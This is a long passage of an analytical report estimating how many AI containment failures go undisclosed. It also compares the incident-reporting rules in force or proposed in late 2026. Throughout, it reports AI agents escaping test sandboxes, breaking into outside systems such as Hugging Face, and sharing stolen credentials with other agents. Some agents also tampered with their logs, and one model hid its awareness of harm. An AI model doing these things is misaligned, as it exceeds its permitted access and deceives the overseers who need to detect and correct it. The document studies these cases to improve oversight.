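Manheim and Lewis describe incentives at every level to stay silent about laboratory incidents. Workers expect blame even when they took all proper precautions, laboratories risk a reprimand or the loss of funding, and the governments behind them risk embarrassment. AI developers and testing firms face similar pressures, although the parallel is weaker for individual engineers.

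These similarities mostly concern what people do once they know about an incident, so they support borrowing the reporting share. They provide little evidence about how often anyone discovers an incident, which most of the differences between the two fields affect.

### Where AI tests differ

The biggest difference between laboratories and AI developers is that developers can keep transcripts. A laboratory that suspects an old infection has to find the worker and take blood, whereas a developer can search its transcripts months later, as Anthropic did for the January incident. Searching raises the detection share and lowers the multiplier, perhaps almost to 1 for serious break-ins at a developer that has searched all its transcripts.

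But a transcript, like a blood sample, can reveal an incident only if someone examines it. Even a thorough review may cover only a small part of the record. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis did not cover the agents' activity in May and June.

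AI incidents are also more likely than laboratory accidents to be linked. According to OpenAI, on 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for agents in other tests to use. Agents in separate evaluations then copied a method that another agent had used to extract files. A laboratory technician's mistake doesn't usually lead colleagues in other buildings to repeat it. Incidents at different companies can also be linked, because companies may share suppliers. TNW reports that three AI labs shared one testing vendor.

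Counting by gap corrects for much of this and lowers the multiplier somewhat. Linked incidents affect the uncertainty more than they affect the multiplier. Six linked break-ins provide less information about the true rate than six unrelated ones would, so any interval calculated as if they were independent is too narrow.

A few companies dominate the AI incident record. In the databases that Allmendinger and colleagues used, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet. One company's reporting policy can therefore greatly change an estimate for AI, whereas a laboratory survey averages over so many workers or institutions that one secretive employer hardly affects the result. Suppose two developers have ten failures each, and one publishes nine while the other publishes one. The average reporting share is 50 per cent,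 but the actual shares are 90 and 10 per cent.

The companies that have disclosed incidents may also be more careful than the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. Shares estimated from their disclosures would then be too high for other companies, and the industry-wide multiplier should be higher. This effect is limited because a company that runs few advanced agents can't have many unreported escapes.

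The multiplier depends only on the share of incidents that go unrecorded, so rapid changes in test volume do not by themselves alter it. If the number of tests doubles and everything else stays the same, the recorded and true totals both double.

Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to misconfiguration. If evaluations also outgrew their checks, detection got worse and the multiplier rose. The live monitoring installed since July should lower it again, so a multiplier for the first half of 2026 may already be out of date.

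Finally, a model may deliberately conceal what it did, which no pathogen can do. When researchers paused Claude Mythos 5 partway through its attack and asked whether it might be causing real harm, Anthropic found that it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of answers, and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

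Concealment would raise the multiplier, though probably not by much for break-ins. Even an agent that tampers with logs, as some tried to do in the Hugging Face case, leaves traces on the victim's machines and in network records. A model that reads a forbidden web page leaves far fewer traces.

Because of these differences, the laboratory multiplier is probably too high for serious break-ins at a developer that has searched its whole archive, and probably too low for a developer that has never searched its own.

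### From disclosed cases to a total

Laboratory workers in Brazil and Kenya reported between 55 and 63 per cent of the accidents they noticed. If AI developers disclose containment failures at the same rate, ten disclosed failures would mean about 16 to 18 noticed failures (10/0.63 to 10/0.55). Dividing that number by the share of all failures that are noticed gives an estimate of the total.

| Detection share | Total for every 10 disclosed |
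|---|---|
| 100% (nothing goes unnoticed) | 16–18 |
| 50% (assumed) | 32–36 |
| 10% (assumed) | about 160–180 |

The 50 and 10 per cent figures are assumptions chosen to show the range. Canadian laboratory staff recognised 44 per cent of the exposures that led to infections, which is close to 50, but the 44 per cent figure is based on nine infections.

The table also assumes that staff recognise every incident they notice. OpenAI's handling of its June alert shows that this is optimistic. If staff recognised 80 per cent of the incidents they noticed, which is also an assumption, the middle row would rise to between 40 and 45.

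The borrowed reporting share measures whether an accident reached a supervisor or an official file, while the AI count uses public disclosures. Multiplying the Brazilian 55 per cent by the 64 per cent of known laboratory infections that appeared in print might give a closer match, at 35 per cent. Ten disclosed failures would then imply 28 known ones instead of 16 to 18. But a developer that searches its own transcripts doesn't depend on employees coming forward, so adjusting for both unreported and unpublished incidents could overcorrect. This estimate uses 55–63 per cent as a stand-in for a figure that nobody has measured.

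Applying this to severe cases requires counting only failures of one level of severity. In six of the recorded containment failures, an agent broke into an outside organisation's systems. Four of these involved Anthropic, and the other two, involving OpenAI, were the break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare statistics service. The British hacking exercise, the false police tip and the agents' first route to the internet were less severe.

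The next table uses a reporting share of 60 per cent. The intervals show which totals could plausibly have produced exactly six recorded cases by chance, if the shares are right and each case is reported independently of the others.

| Detection share | Estimated break-ins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (nothing goes unnoticed) | 10 | 6–17 |
| 50% (assumed) | 20 | 9–39 |
| 10% (assumed) | 100 | 39–214 |

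The real uncertainty is larger because the cases were not found independently. Four of the six came from one partner's tests and one chain of searches.

The starting count of six may also be too low. Anthropic's October report includes a case in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, although Anthropic considers that group of cases significantly less severe. OpenAI's technical report describes agents in an unrelated research task that found six Hugging Face users' exposed credentials on 26 May and used them to create a repository on the site. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) names Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, but its summary is machine-written and doesn't separate what each company's models did. If the Anthropic case, the OpenAI case,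 Meta and Moonshot each added one break-in, the count would be ten, and the estimates would rise to 33 if half of break-ins are noticed and 167 if a tenth are.

A more basic objection is that these totals imply more undiscovered break-ins than seems likely. At a detection share of 50 per cent, the multiplier of 3.3 raises Anthropic's four break-ins to 13, which would leave nine undiscovered. Yet Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, though the search may have missed something.

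It makes more sense to treat the companies separately. Anthropic's count of four needs little or no correction. OpenAI's count of two rises to about seven at a detection share of 50 per cent and 33 at 10 per cent. The combined total for the two companies is then about 11 or 37, compared with 20 or 100 when the same multiplier is applied to everything.

The lower totals are more believable for these two companies, but they leave out every other developer. The formula gives zero for any company with no disclosed break-ins, so an estimate of that company's hidden cases has to start from the number of tests.

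### From searched runs to unsearched ones

Anthropic found three incidents in the 141,006 runs it examined in July. Suppose other developers have a million similar runs that nobody has searched. At the same rate, those runs would contain

3 / 141,006 × 1,000,000 ≈ 21

incidents. Three is a small number, so the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 4 to 62.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent. All three incidents came from environments built by one partner, Irregular, after a misunderstanding between the two companies about internet access. Without the misunderstanding, the July search might have found nothing. The rule for searches that find nothing would then have given a 95 per cent upper limit of 3/141,006, or 21 per million, which is the same as the best estimate from the three incidents.

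For an open connection, the environment is a better unit than the run, because repeating a well-sealed test doesn't create a new gap. Anthropic hasn't published the number of environments in its July search, but it says evaluations can involve hundreds or thousands of runs. A reasonable assumption is 1,000 runs per environment. The search would then have covered 141 environments, three of which led to break-ins. That is 2.1 per cent, with an interval of 0.4 to 6.1 per cent if the environments were independent. The estimate for a million unsearched runs therefore depends on how many environments they came from.

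| Runs per environment (assumed) | Environments in a million runs | Expected break-in incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 213 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2 |

The differences between the rows are somewhat exaggerated. A leaky environment causes a break-in only if a model finds and uses the leak, which is less likely in 100 runs than in 10,000, so 213 is probably too high and 2 too low. Still, the estimate for a million runs depends heavily on how many environments they cover, and that number is more useful than the number of runs searched. A developer that reports only the number of runs leaves it out.

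The three environments weren't independent either, because one misunderstanding affected them all. Grouping them by builder leaves one faulty builder in 141,006 runs, or about seven per million runs, with an interval from 0.2 to 40. If each faulty builder causes three incidents, the estimate is still 21 incidents per million runs, but the interval now runs from about 0.5 to 119. Even this interval assumes that every faulty builder causes exactly three incidents, and the January case has since raised Irregular's total to four.

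The incident rate in the unsearched tests therefore depends heavily on who built them. Another lab that used the same vendor with the same misunderstanding could have a rate as high as Anthropic's or higher, while one that built its own tests and sealed them properly could have no incidents of this kind. This does not cover agents that exploit a flaw in a sealed sandbox, as OpenAI's did. Those incidents depend more on what the model can do, and the July search found none.

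The estimate also depends heavily on which evaluations count as "similar". The rate in Anthropic's later, much broader search was thousands of times lower, so applying the July rate to ordinary evaluations would greatly overestimate their incidents.

The figure of one million unsearched runs is also an assumption. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, but doesn't say how many resemble the risky ones. Adding the six known break-ins to the 21 estimated here gives 27, which is not far from the 20 in the earlier calculation, but the agreement is a coincidence of two assumptions. With five million unsearched runs, the bottom-up estimate would be 106 before adding the known cases.

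### The input that matters most

The next table starts from the estimate of 20 break-ins, which uses six known cases, a reporting share of 60 per cent, a recognition share of 100 per cent and a detection share of 50 per cent. Each row changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

| Input changed | Range | Estimated break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting share, between the Kenyan and Brazilian figures | 63–55% | 19–22 |
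| Reporting share, across the Brazilian study's 95% interval | 72–38% | 17–32 |
| Break-ins on record | 6–10 | 20–33 |
| Recognition share (assumed) | 100–50% | 20–40 |
| Detection share (assumed) | 90–10% | 11–100 |

The detection share affects the estimate most. Replacing the Brazilian reporting share with the Kenyan one changes the total by about three break-ins, while varying the detection share across its assumed range changes it by nearly 90.

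Detection ranks first only because its range is the widest, but there is little basis for a narrower one. Before July, Anthropic's ordinary checks had caught none of its four break-ins. If the four were independent, that result would be compatible with any detection share up to 60 per cent. They shared a cause, so even that limit is doubtful. After the large search, Anthropic's detection share for break-ins may be close to 100 per cent. A plausible range for the industry has to cover both developers that have done such a search and developers that have not.

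Because the formula divides by the detection share, a change in a low share affects the estimate more than the same change in a high one. Cutting the share from 90 to 80 per cent adds about one break-in to the estimate, while cutting it from 20 to 10 per cent adds 50. Finding out whether the worst developers notice a fifth or a tenth of their escapes is therefore much more important than measuring precisely how many the best developers notice.

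If nothing is known about detection, the total has no upper limit. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends reporting harm rates estimated from incident databases as a range that widens as the assumed fraction of unreported incidents grows. If developers detect between 10 and 100 per cent of break-ins, the total is between 10 and 100, before allowing for chance. Lowering the maximum would require evidence that developers notice more than a tenth of their break-ins.

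Laboratory surveys can't provide that evidence, since they ask people about accidents they noticed. Planted cases and samples of unflagged transcripts could measure detection directly, but only at developers willing to run the checks. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected reports of AI models scheming from posts on X, similarly concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that nobody can determine how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

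### Other published figures

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of undisclosed AI containment failures that separates detection from reporting. The closest calculation is in Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026), an article whose byline the site labels as fictional. It divides Anthropic's 141,006 runs by three to get one escape per 47,002 sessions. At that rate, it predicts about eight escapes a year for 1,000 sessions a day, and 77,655 a year, costing $379 billion, for ten million sessions a day.

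The division is correct, but the projection has all the problems of the simple bottom-up estimate. It treats the three incidents as independent and does not specify how many environments the future sessions would use. Even if the incidents were independent, the projected figure of eight could range from about two to 23 by chance alone. The larger projections take a rate from hacking tests run with safeguards switched off and apply it to everyday use. The article concedes that the rate for ordinary tasks could be 100 times lower and that nobody has measured it. It also predicts future escapes rather than correcting for past ones missing from the record.

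Mills reports tens of thousands of incidents, which is closer to a hidden total but covers a much broader category of misbehaviour. Mills's sources expected the number to keep growing. This figure can easily be consistent with the estimate here. Among 20,000 incidents, 20 break-ins would be one in 1,000, and 100 would be one in 200. No source has published the real proportion.

Researchers who work with AI incident data have mostly avoided giving a number. Abraham and colleagues conclude that current reporting can't support exact estimates of risk, and suggest that experts place each type of incident in a phase, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says underreporting probably far outweighs the other biases in the AI Incident Database, but gives no figure. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture–recapture to actions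 missing from agents' logs. All its data are synthetic, so it tests the method but doesn't estimate how many real actions went unrecorded.

Other fields offer a rough check on the multiplier. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites French research on 59,714 road casualties, of which the police had recorded 37.7 per cent, a multiplier of about 2.7. A later French correction multiplied the national police count by 3.4. In Queensland, about two thirds of road injuries had no matching police record, a multiplier of about 3. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records include between 53 and 72 per cent of fatal incidents, a multiplier of 1.4 to 1.9.

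The multiplier of 3.3 behind the estimate of 20 break-ins is similar to the road figures, but this is not evidence that developers notice half of their escapes. An injured driver knows about the crash and may well go to hospital, which creates a second record. Most organisations that an AI agent broke into did not know it had happened. For developers that haven't searched their transcripts, a multiplier taken from road accidents is more likely to be too low than too high.

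## Reporting rules that would shrink the gap

Most reporting rules make people pass on incidents they already know about, which raises the reporting share. The number of undisclosed AI break-ins depends more on how many anyone notices. In the estimate of 20 break-ins, raising the reporting share from 60 to 100 per cent would add four cases to the six on record and leave ten unnoticed. The most useful rules would therefore also make developers search for break-ins, or let outsiders check whether they have.

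### Mandatory reporting with inspection

Canadian laboratories must keep an internal record of every safety incident. During inspections, officials compare that record with the reports the regulator received, as Balbontin and colleagues describe. This makes logged incidents more likely to reach the regulator. Even a partial check can catch omissions. If a laboratory had failed to report one in ten of its logged incidents, an inspector who picked 20 entries at random would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one unreported incident. If it had failed to report only one in 100, the chance would be 18 per cent.

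An inspection uncovered incidents from as far back as 2016, so the check can work, though slowly. But inspectors have less to compare when a laboratory keeps a sparse log.

AI inspectors could do better, because agents leave transcripts whether or not anyone thinks an incident has occurred. An inspector could compare a developer's incident tickets with its reports, as in Canada, to check whether it reports the incidents it finds. The inspector could then read a sample of transcripts, or plant known cases among them, to check whether the developer misses incidents.

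These reporting rules depend on developers keeping the evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers retain agents' activity logs and information about the tools the agents used, and give both to investigators on request. But agents may interfere with those records. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

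Canada's experience also suggests that listing specific examples on a reporting form is an easy way to improve recognition. In March 2018 the regulator added questions to its form with examples of human factors, such as departing from a procedure. Human factors rose from 13 per cent of the causes that laboratories cited in 2017 to 22 per cent in 2018. Some of that rise may have come from people ticking a box just because it was there. Still, a form that listed "model reached the internet without permission" would have given OpenAI's on-call staff a category for what they saw in June.

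### Mandatory reporting with penalties

The American select agent programme requires laboratories to notify it immediately of a theft, loss or release, and to send a full form within seven days. Splitting the report is sensible because staff rarely know the cause on the first day. An institution that fails to report can be fined up to $500,000 per violation.

Penalties are meant to make institutions report incidents they know about but would prefer to keep quiet. The evidence that penalties work is weak. Reports to the programme rose sharply between 2004 and 2010, but officials attributed the increase to outreach. The threat of a fine also didn't help anyone recognise the failed pathogen treatments that auditors later found, since the programme's forms had no question about them.

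The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A developer that hid a known incident for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. Daily fines encourage developers to report on time, but a developer that has already missed the deadline by months may decide to stay silent, because reporting would expose it to a large fine.

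The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill, partly deals with this by requiring the government, when setting a fine, to consider whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation. A fixed reduction in the fine for late but voluntary reports would be more predictable.

Ross and Harper caution against tighter laboratory regulation where nobody is likely to enforce it. They also mention a more ordinary failure, in which a laboratory's safety strategy requires staff to report accidents but provides no money for reporting.

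### Confidential reporting without punishment

Pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go straight to the regulator, and NASA removes names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

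*Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, credits this bargain with much of aviation's safety record. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes and can demand documents. Aviation also became safer through better aircraft, training and traffic control, so the accident rate is poor evidence of how much the reporting system contributed. A count of voluntary reports also can't show what share of incidents people report.

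Biologists have considered copying the system. In 2014 the Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, which advised the American government on dangerous pathogens, recommended a voluntary, anonymous and non-punitive reporting system for research laboratories. Such a system should help most where people keep quiet because they fear blame, which was the reason 45 per cent of the Chinese nurses gave. It would help less with the laboratory animal workers in Brazil, most of whom thought their accidents were too minor to report.

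The closest AI proposal is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also in the House. It would bar anyone from using a developer's report as evidence against that developer in court, and bar governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The developer would still be liable if someone established the facts independently. Failing to report would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day.

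That combination seems better than either half alone, but it has two weaknesses. The immunity covers only the company, so an engineer whose mistake left a connection open could still lose a promotion over it. If five reports showed that a developer kept using the same careless supplier, the regulator could step in to prevent a risk to public safety but could not use those reports to penalise the developer.

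### Notice to affected parties

Requiring a developer to tell an organisation about a break-in mainly improves reporting, because the developer can no longer count on the organisation not knowing. It sometimes improves detection too, because the organisation can search its own logs and may find damage or further intrusions missing from the developer's transcripts.

Data protection law does little to shrink the gap. Under the European Union's rules, an organisation usually has to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it. That puts the duty on the victim, and most organisations that an AI agent broke into didn't know it had happened. None of the three House bills would require a developer to warn the owner of a system its model had entered. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies notify users and operators, but only about a government order to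 restrict or shut down a system.

A notice deadline would save less time than it seems, because it would start only when the lab discovers the incident. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, and Anthropic itself didn't know about it for the first 72. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut the delay to 75 days.

Attempts to notify an organisation can also fail because nobody answers. Anthropic initially reached only two of the three organisations in its July cases. A workable rule would require the laboratory to document its attempt and the regulator to take over if that attempt failed.

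### Independent investigators

Outside investigators mostly improve recognition, because they can classify an event without worrying about how the classification will affect the company. They can also find incidents that nobody had identified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and attempts to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR non-public information for the report. Most of the 44 may be too mild to count as containment failures. But this single review with inside access, finished two months before the summer's disclosures, found several times as many cases as the nine traced earlier.

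METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

At present the developer decides how much outside examination an incident gets. Common Dreams reports that two experts who called for a federal investigative body pointed out that the only people known to have examined the Hugging Face breach did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". In their view, no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine it. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents had experimented with altering their records, so someone other than the developer should check where the records came from.

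An investigative body that isn't established by law may not last. The American government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, modelled on the NTSB. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the board's investigation of an intrusion at Microsoft, but notes that the board could not compel evidence and that a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of another investigation.

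The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give annual auditors access to records, systems and staff, but their job would be to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. According to the essay, the bill gives the government no subpoena power to follow up an incident report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, also a House bill, would allow subpoenas to establish whether a developer has complied with its reporting duty.

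### Duties on testing firms

Outside firms build or run some of the riskiest tests, but the FRONTIER Act places the reporting duty on the developer. If an escape happens on a tester's machines, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of it, and the bill doesn't require an ordinary testing firm to tell anyone.

The bill does put a duty on the licensed auditors that the largest developers would have to hire. An auditor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. A break-in at one company would fall far below that threshold. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, went further in one respect. Developers would have had to report potential hazards their auditors discovered, according to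 the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A direct duty on testing firms would give the regulator a second source. Suppose a developer reports 60 per cent of the incidents both parties know about, and a testing firm independently reports half. The regulator would then hear about

1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

or 80 per cent of them. The real gain would be smaller, since a firm that depends on the developer for work is likely to stay quiet about the same cases. It would also have added nothing in Anthropic's four incidents until someone searched the transcripts, because neither company had noticed them.

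### Whistleblower protection

An employee can report an incident that the employer has decided not to disclose. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. It protects only reports about violations of the law or dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, so an engineer who reported a small sandbox escape might not be protected.

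The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the Department of Commerce. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill contains no protection for employees who do so, although an earlier draft had detailed rules. The bill would also override state laws on incident reporting, auditing and transparency. It is less clear whether state whistleblower protections would survive.

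Nobody has measured well how many AI incidents such protection would bring out. The best evidence, which is indirect, is that the Chinese nurses without permanent contracts reported less. But employees can only disclose what someone inside knows, and in the known Anthropic cases most of the delay came before anyone inside knew.

### The AI rules in December 2026

The European Union and California already require developers to report some AI incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed nothing comparable. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since 23 July. The last three rows of the table therefore describe proposals.

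| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, mainly death or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Exempt before a model reaches the market, except for real-world testing; disputed |
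| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Leaves out deception in tests designed to produce it |
| New York RAISE | As in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
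| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to model weights; catastrophic harm; loss of control; deception as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under Secretary of Commerce, or police in the 24-hour cases | Covers internal use; leaves out deception in tests designed to produce it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft of weights; some dangerous capabilities; some near misses | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | Leaves out behaviour that only a purpose-built test produced, if it doesn't indicate how the model behaves in use |
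| AI Kill Switch Act | Sabotaging a shutdown; hiding from monitoring; loss of control; 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | Leaves out red-teaming and other structured testing |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, or 24 hours if lives are at risk, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The audit requirement starts in 2028,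 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would displace the reporting rules of all three states if Congress passed it in its present form.

The most relevant European reporting duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic does. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

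According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to file when they are unsure whether the law applies.

### The European research exemption

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about how this exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

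One side reads the Act literally. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it exempts testing before release and that the reporting duty relates to market access. On this reading, OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face incident, because the model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype.

The opposing argument is that a test stops being contained once the model operates inside another company's servers, whatever the developer intended. That is a reasonable definition of "real-world", but the exception may have been written for planned trials. A narrower argument that avoids this question is that an exemption for unreleased models can't easily cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach, if it was already on sale by then.

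Companies have sometimes reported anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had found the incident, so the law led to the filing but not to the discovery.

The Commission's inquiries may settle part of the dispute. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes lawyers contesting the Act's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

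### The Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But the breach happened during a structured test, and the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers. The same exclusion applies to the bill's reporting duty.

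The sponsors probably didn't foresee this. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

The exclusion arguably wouldn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and a model that has reached another company's database is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a developer's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

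Reporting rules need to exclude some misbehaviour in tests, because developers provoke it on purpose. If they had to report every attempted escape in a contrived test, the serious cases would be hard to find. It would be better to base the exclusion on where the effects occur. Misbehaviour that stays within the test would be exempt, but developers would have to report any model that reaches a system its operator had put off limits, whatever the test was for.

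### Three cases under the rules

The next table applies each rule to three of the 2026 cases, assuming the rule was in force and covered the developer. The dates count from the day the developer learned of the incident. Anthropic learned of its January incident in August but has not said on which day.

| Rule | Hugging Face intrusion (known 20 July) | Anthropic's January incident (known in August) | False police tip (known 28 September) |
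|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, by 25 July, unless the exemption applies | Doubtful, because the model was an early version; otherwise five days after discovery | Probably not, as it did no serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Only if the deception clause applies, by 4 August | No | No |
| New York RAISE | Only if the deception clause applies, by 23 July | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, by 23 July | Unclear; if so, within 72 hours of discovery | Unlikely; if so, by 1 October |
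| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, by 27 July | Probably not, because the test was designed to produce hacking | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

None of the 18 cells is a clear yes. The Hugging Face case comes closest, but OpenAI announced it the day after making the connection. The public was already best informed about that case, so these rules would have added the least there.

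Which incidents must be reported depends on what "loss of control" means. The FRONTIER Act drops California's requirement of death or injury but doesn't define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets it to cover any model that breaks out of its sandbox, and asks the sponsors to write that into the bill. That interpretation might still exclude Anthropic's January incident, because the model used a connection that someone had left open. A definition based on the limits the operator intended would cover both sandbox breakouts and the January incident.

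The wording that determines when the reporting period starts matters nearly as much. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That seems to cover a developer whose staff have the facts but haven't concluded that there was an incident. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a way through the network. If those facts were sufficient, a report was due by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Nobody can say whether a regulator would have acted on it in time.

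In contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report after it "becomes aware" of an incident, which makes it easier for the company to argue that facts it didn't recognise don't count.

None of the rules would have revealed the police tip or the January incident sooner. In both cases, the developer had the evidence for months without knowing it, so the reporting period had not started.

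The AI Incident Reporting Act has the most promising clause for near misses. It covers incidents that were reasonably likely to happen and were prevented only by luck or a third party's actions. In the British hacking exercise, for instance, a software maintainer refused malicious code from an agent. But the clause applies only if the incident would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, which excludes most sandbox escapes.

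### Signs that a rule is working

If a new rule works, the number of reports should rise at first. A government that judged the rule by whether reported incidents fell would conclude that the rule had failed. A rise is only weak evidence of success, though, because incidents themselves may have become more common.

In the Canadian figures from Balbontin and colleagues, reports of exposures more than doubled in 2018, the year of the new form, but it is hard to tell whether better reporting explains the rise. Laboratories rated 57 per cent of that year's exposures as minor, compared with 48 per cent over the whole period, as we would expect if they were reporting more of their small accidents. But reports of incidents without an exposure, such as finding a pathogen the laboratory had no licence for, rose only from 63 to 70. If the only change had been that laboratories were more aware of their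 duty to report, both kinds of report should have risen sharply.

As reporting improves, minor incidents should make up a growing share of reports, because serious ones were already more likely to be reported. In the invented example with 20 serious and 80 minor incidents, 16 serious and eight minor ones were reported. If a new rule raised those numbers to 18 and 40, minor incidents would go from 33 to 69 per cent of reports, even though the incidents themselves had not changed. Since reporters usually rate severity themselves, the regulator should re-rate a sample to check that serious incidents aren't being recorded as minor.

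Lags should also shorten, but the first thorough search will make them look longer, as the Canadian inspection did. To avoid this, a regulator can group incidents by the quarter in which they happened, wait a year, and then calculate what fraction of each quarter's incidents known by then came to light within 90 days. It should measure discovery and disclosure separately, since a reporting deadline can shorten only the time after discovery.

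The best test of a developer's reporting is the share of incidents found by outsiders that the developer had already reported. Suppose independent researchers trace ten incidents from evidence on public websites, and the developer had already reported eight of them to the regulator. The developer's reports then cover about 80 per cent of incidents of that kind. Unlike the number of reports, this figure doesn't rise just because incidents have become more common. It depends on detection, recognition and reporting, so a developer can't improve it by filing reports faster while searching less.

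This measure has limits too. Outsiders see only incidents that leave traces outside the developer, and ten cases give a wide interval, from about 44 to 97 per cent. The test also requires outsiders to keep looking with the same effort. If they lose funding or interest, the share of incidents they discover will fall even if reporting has not improved.

### Report overload and exposed weaknesses

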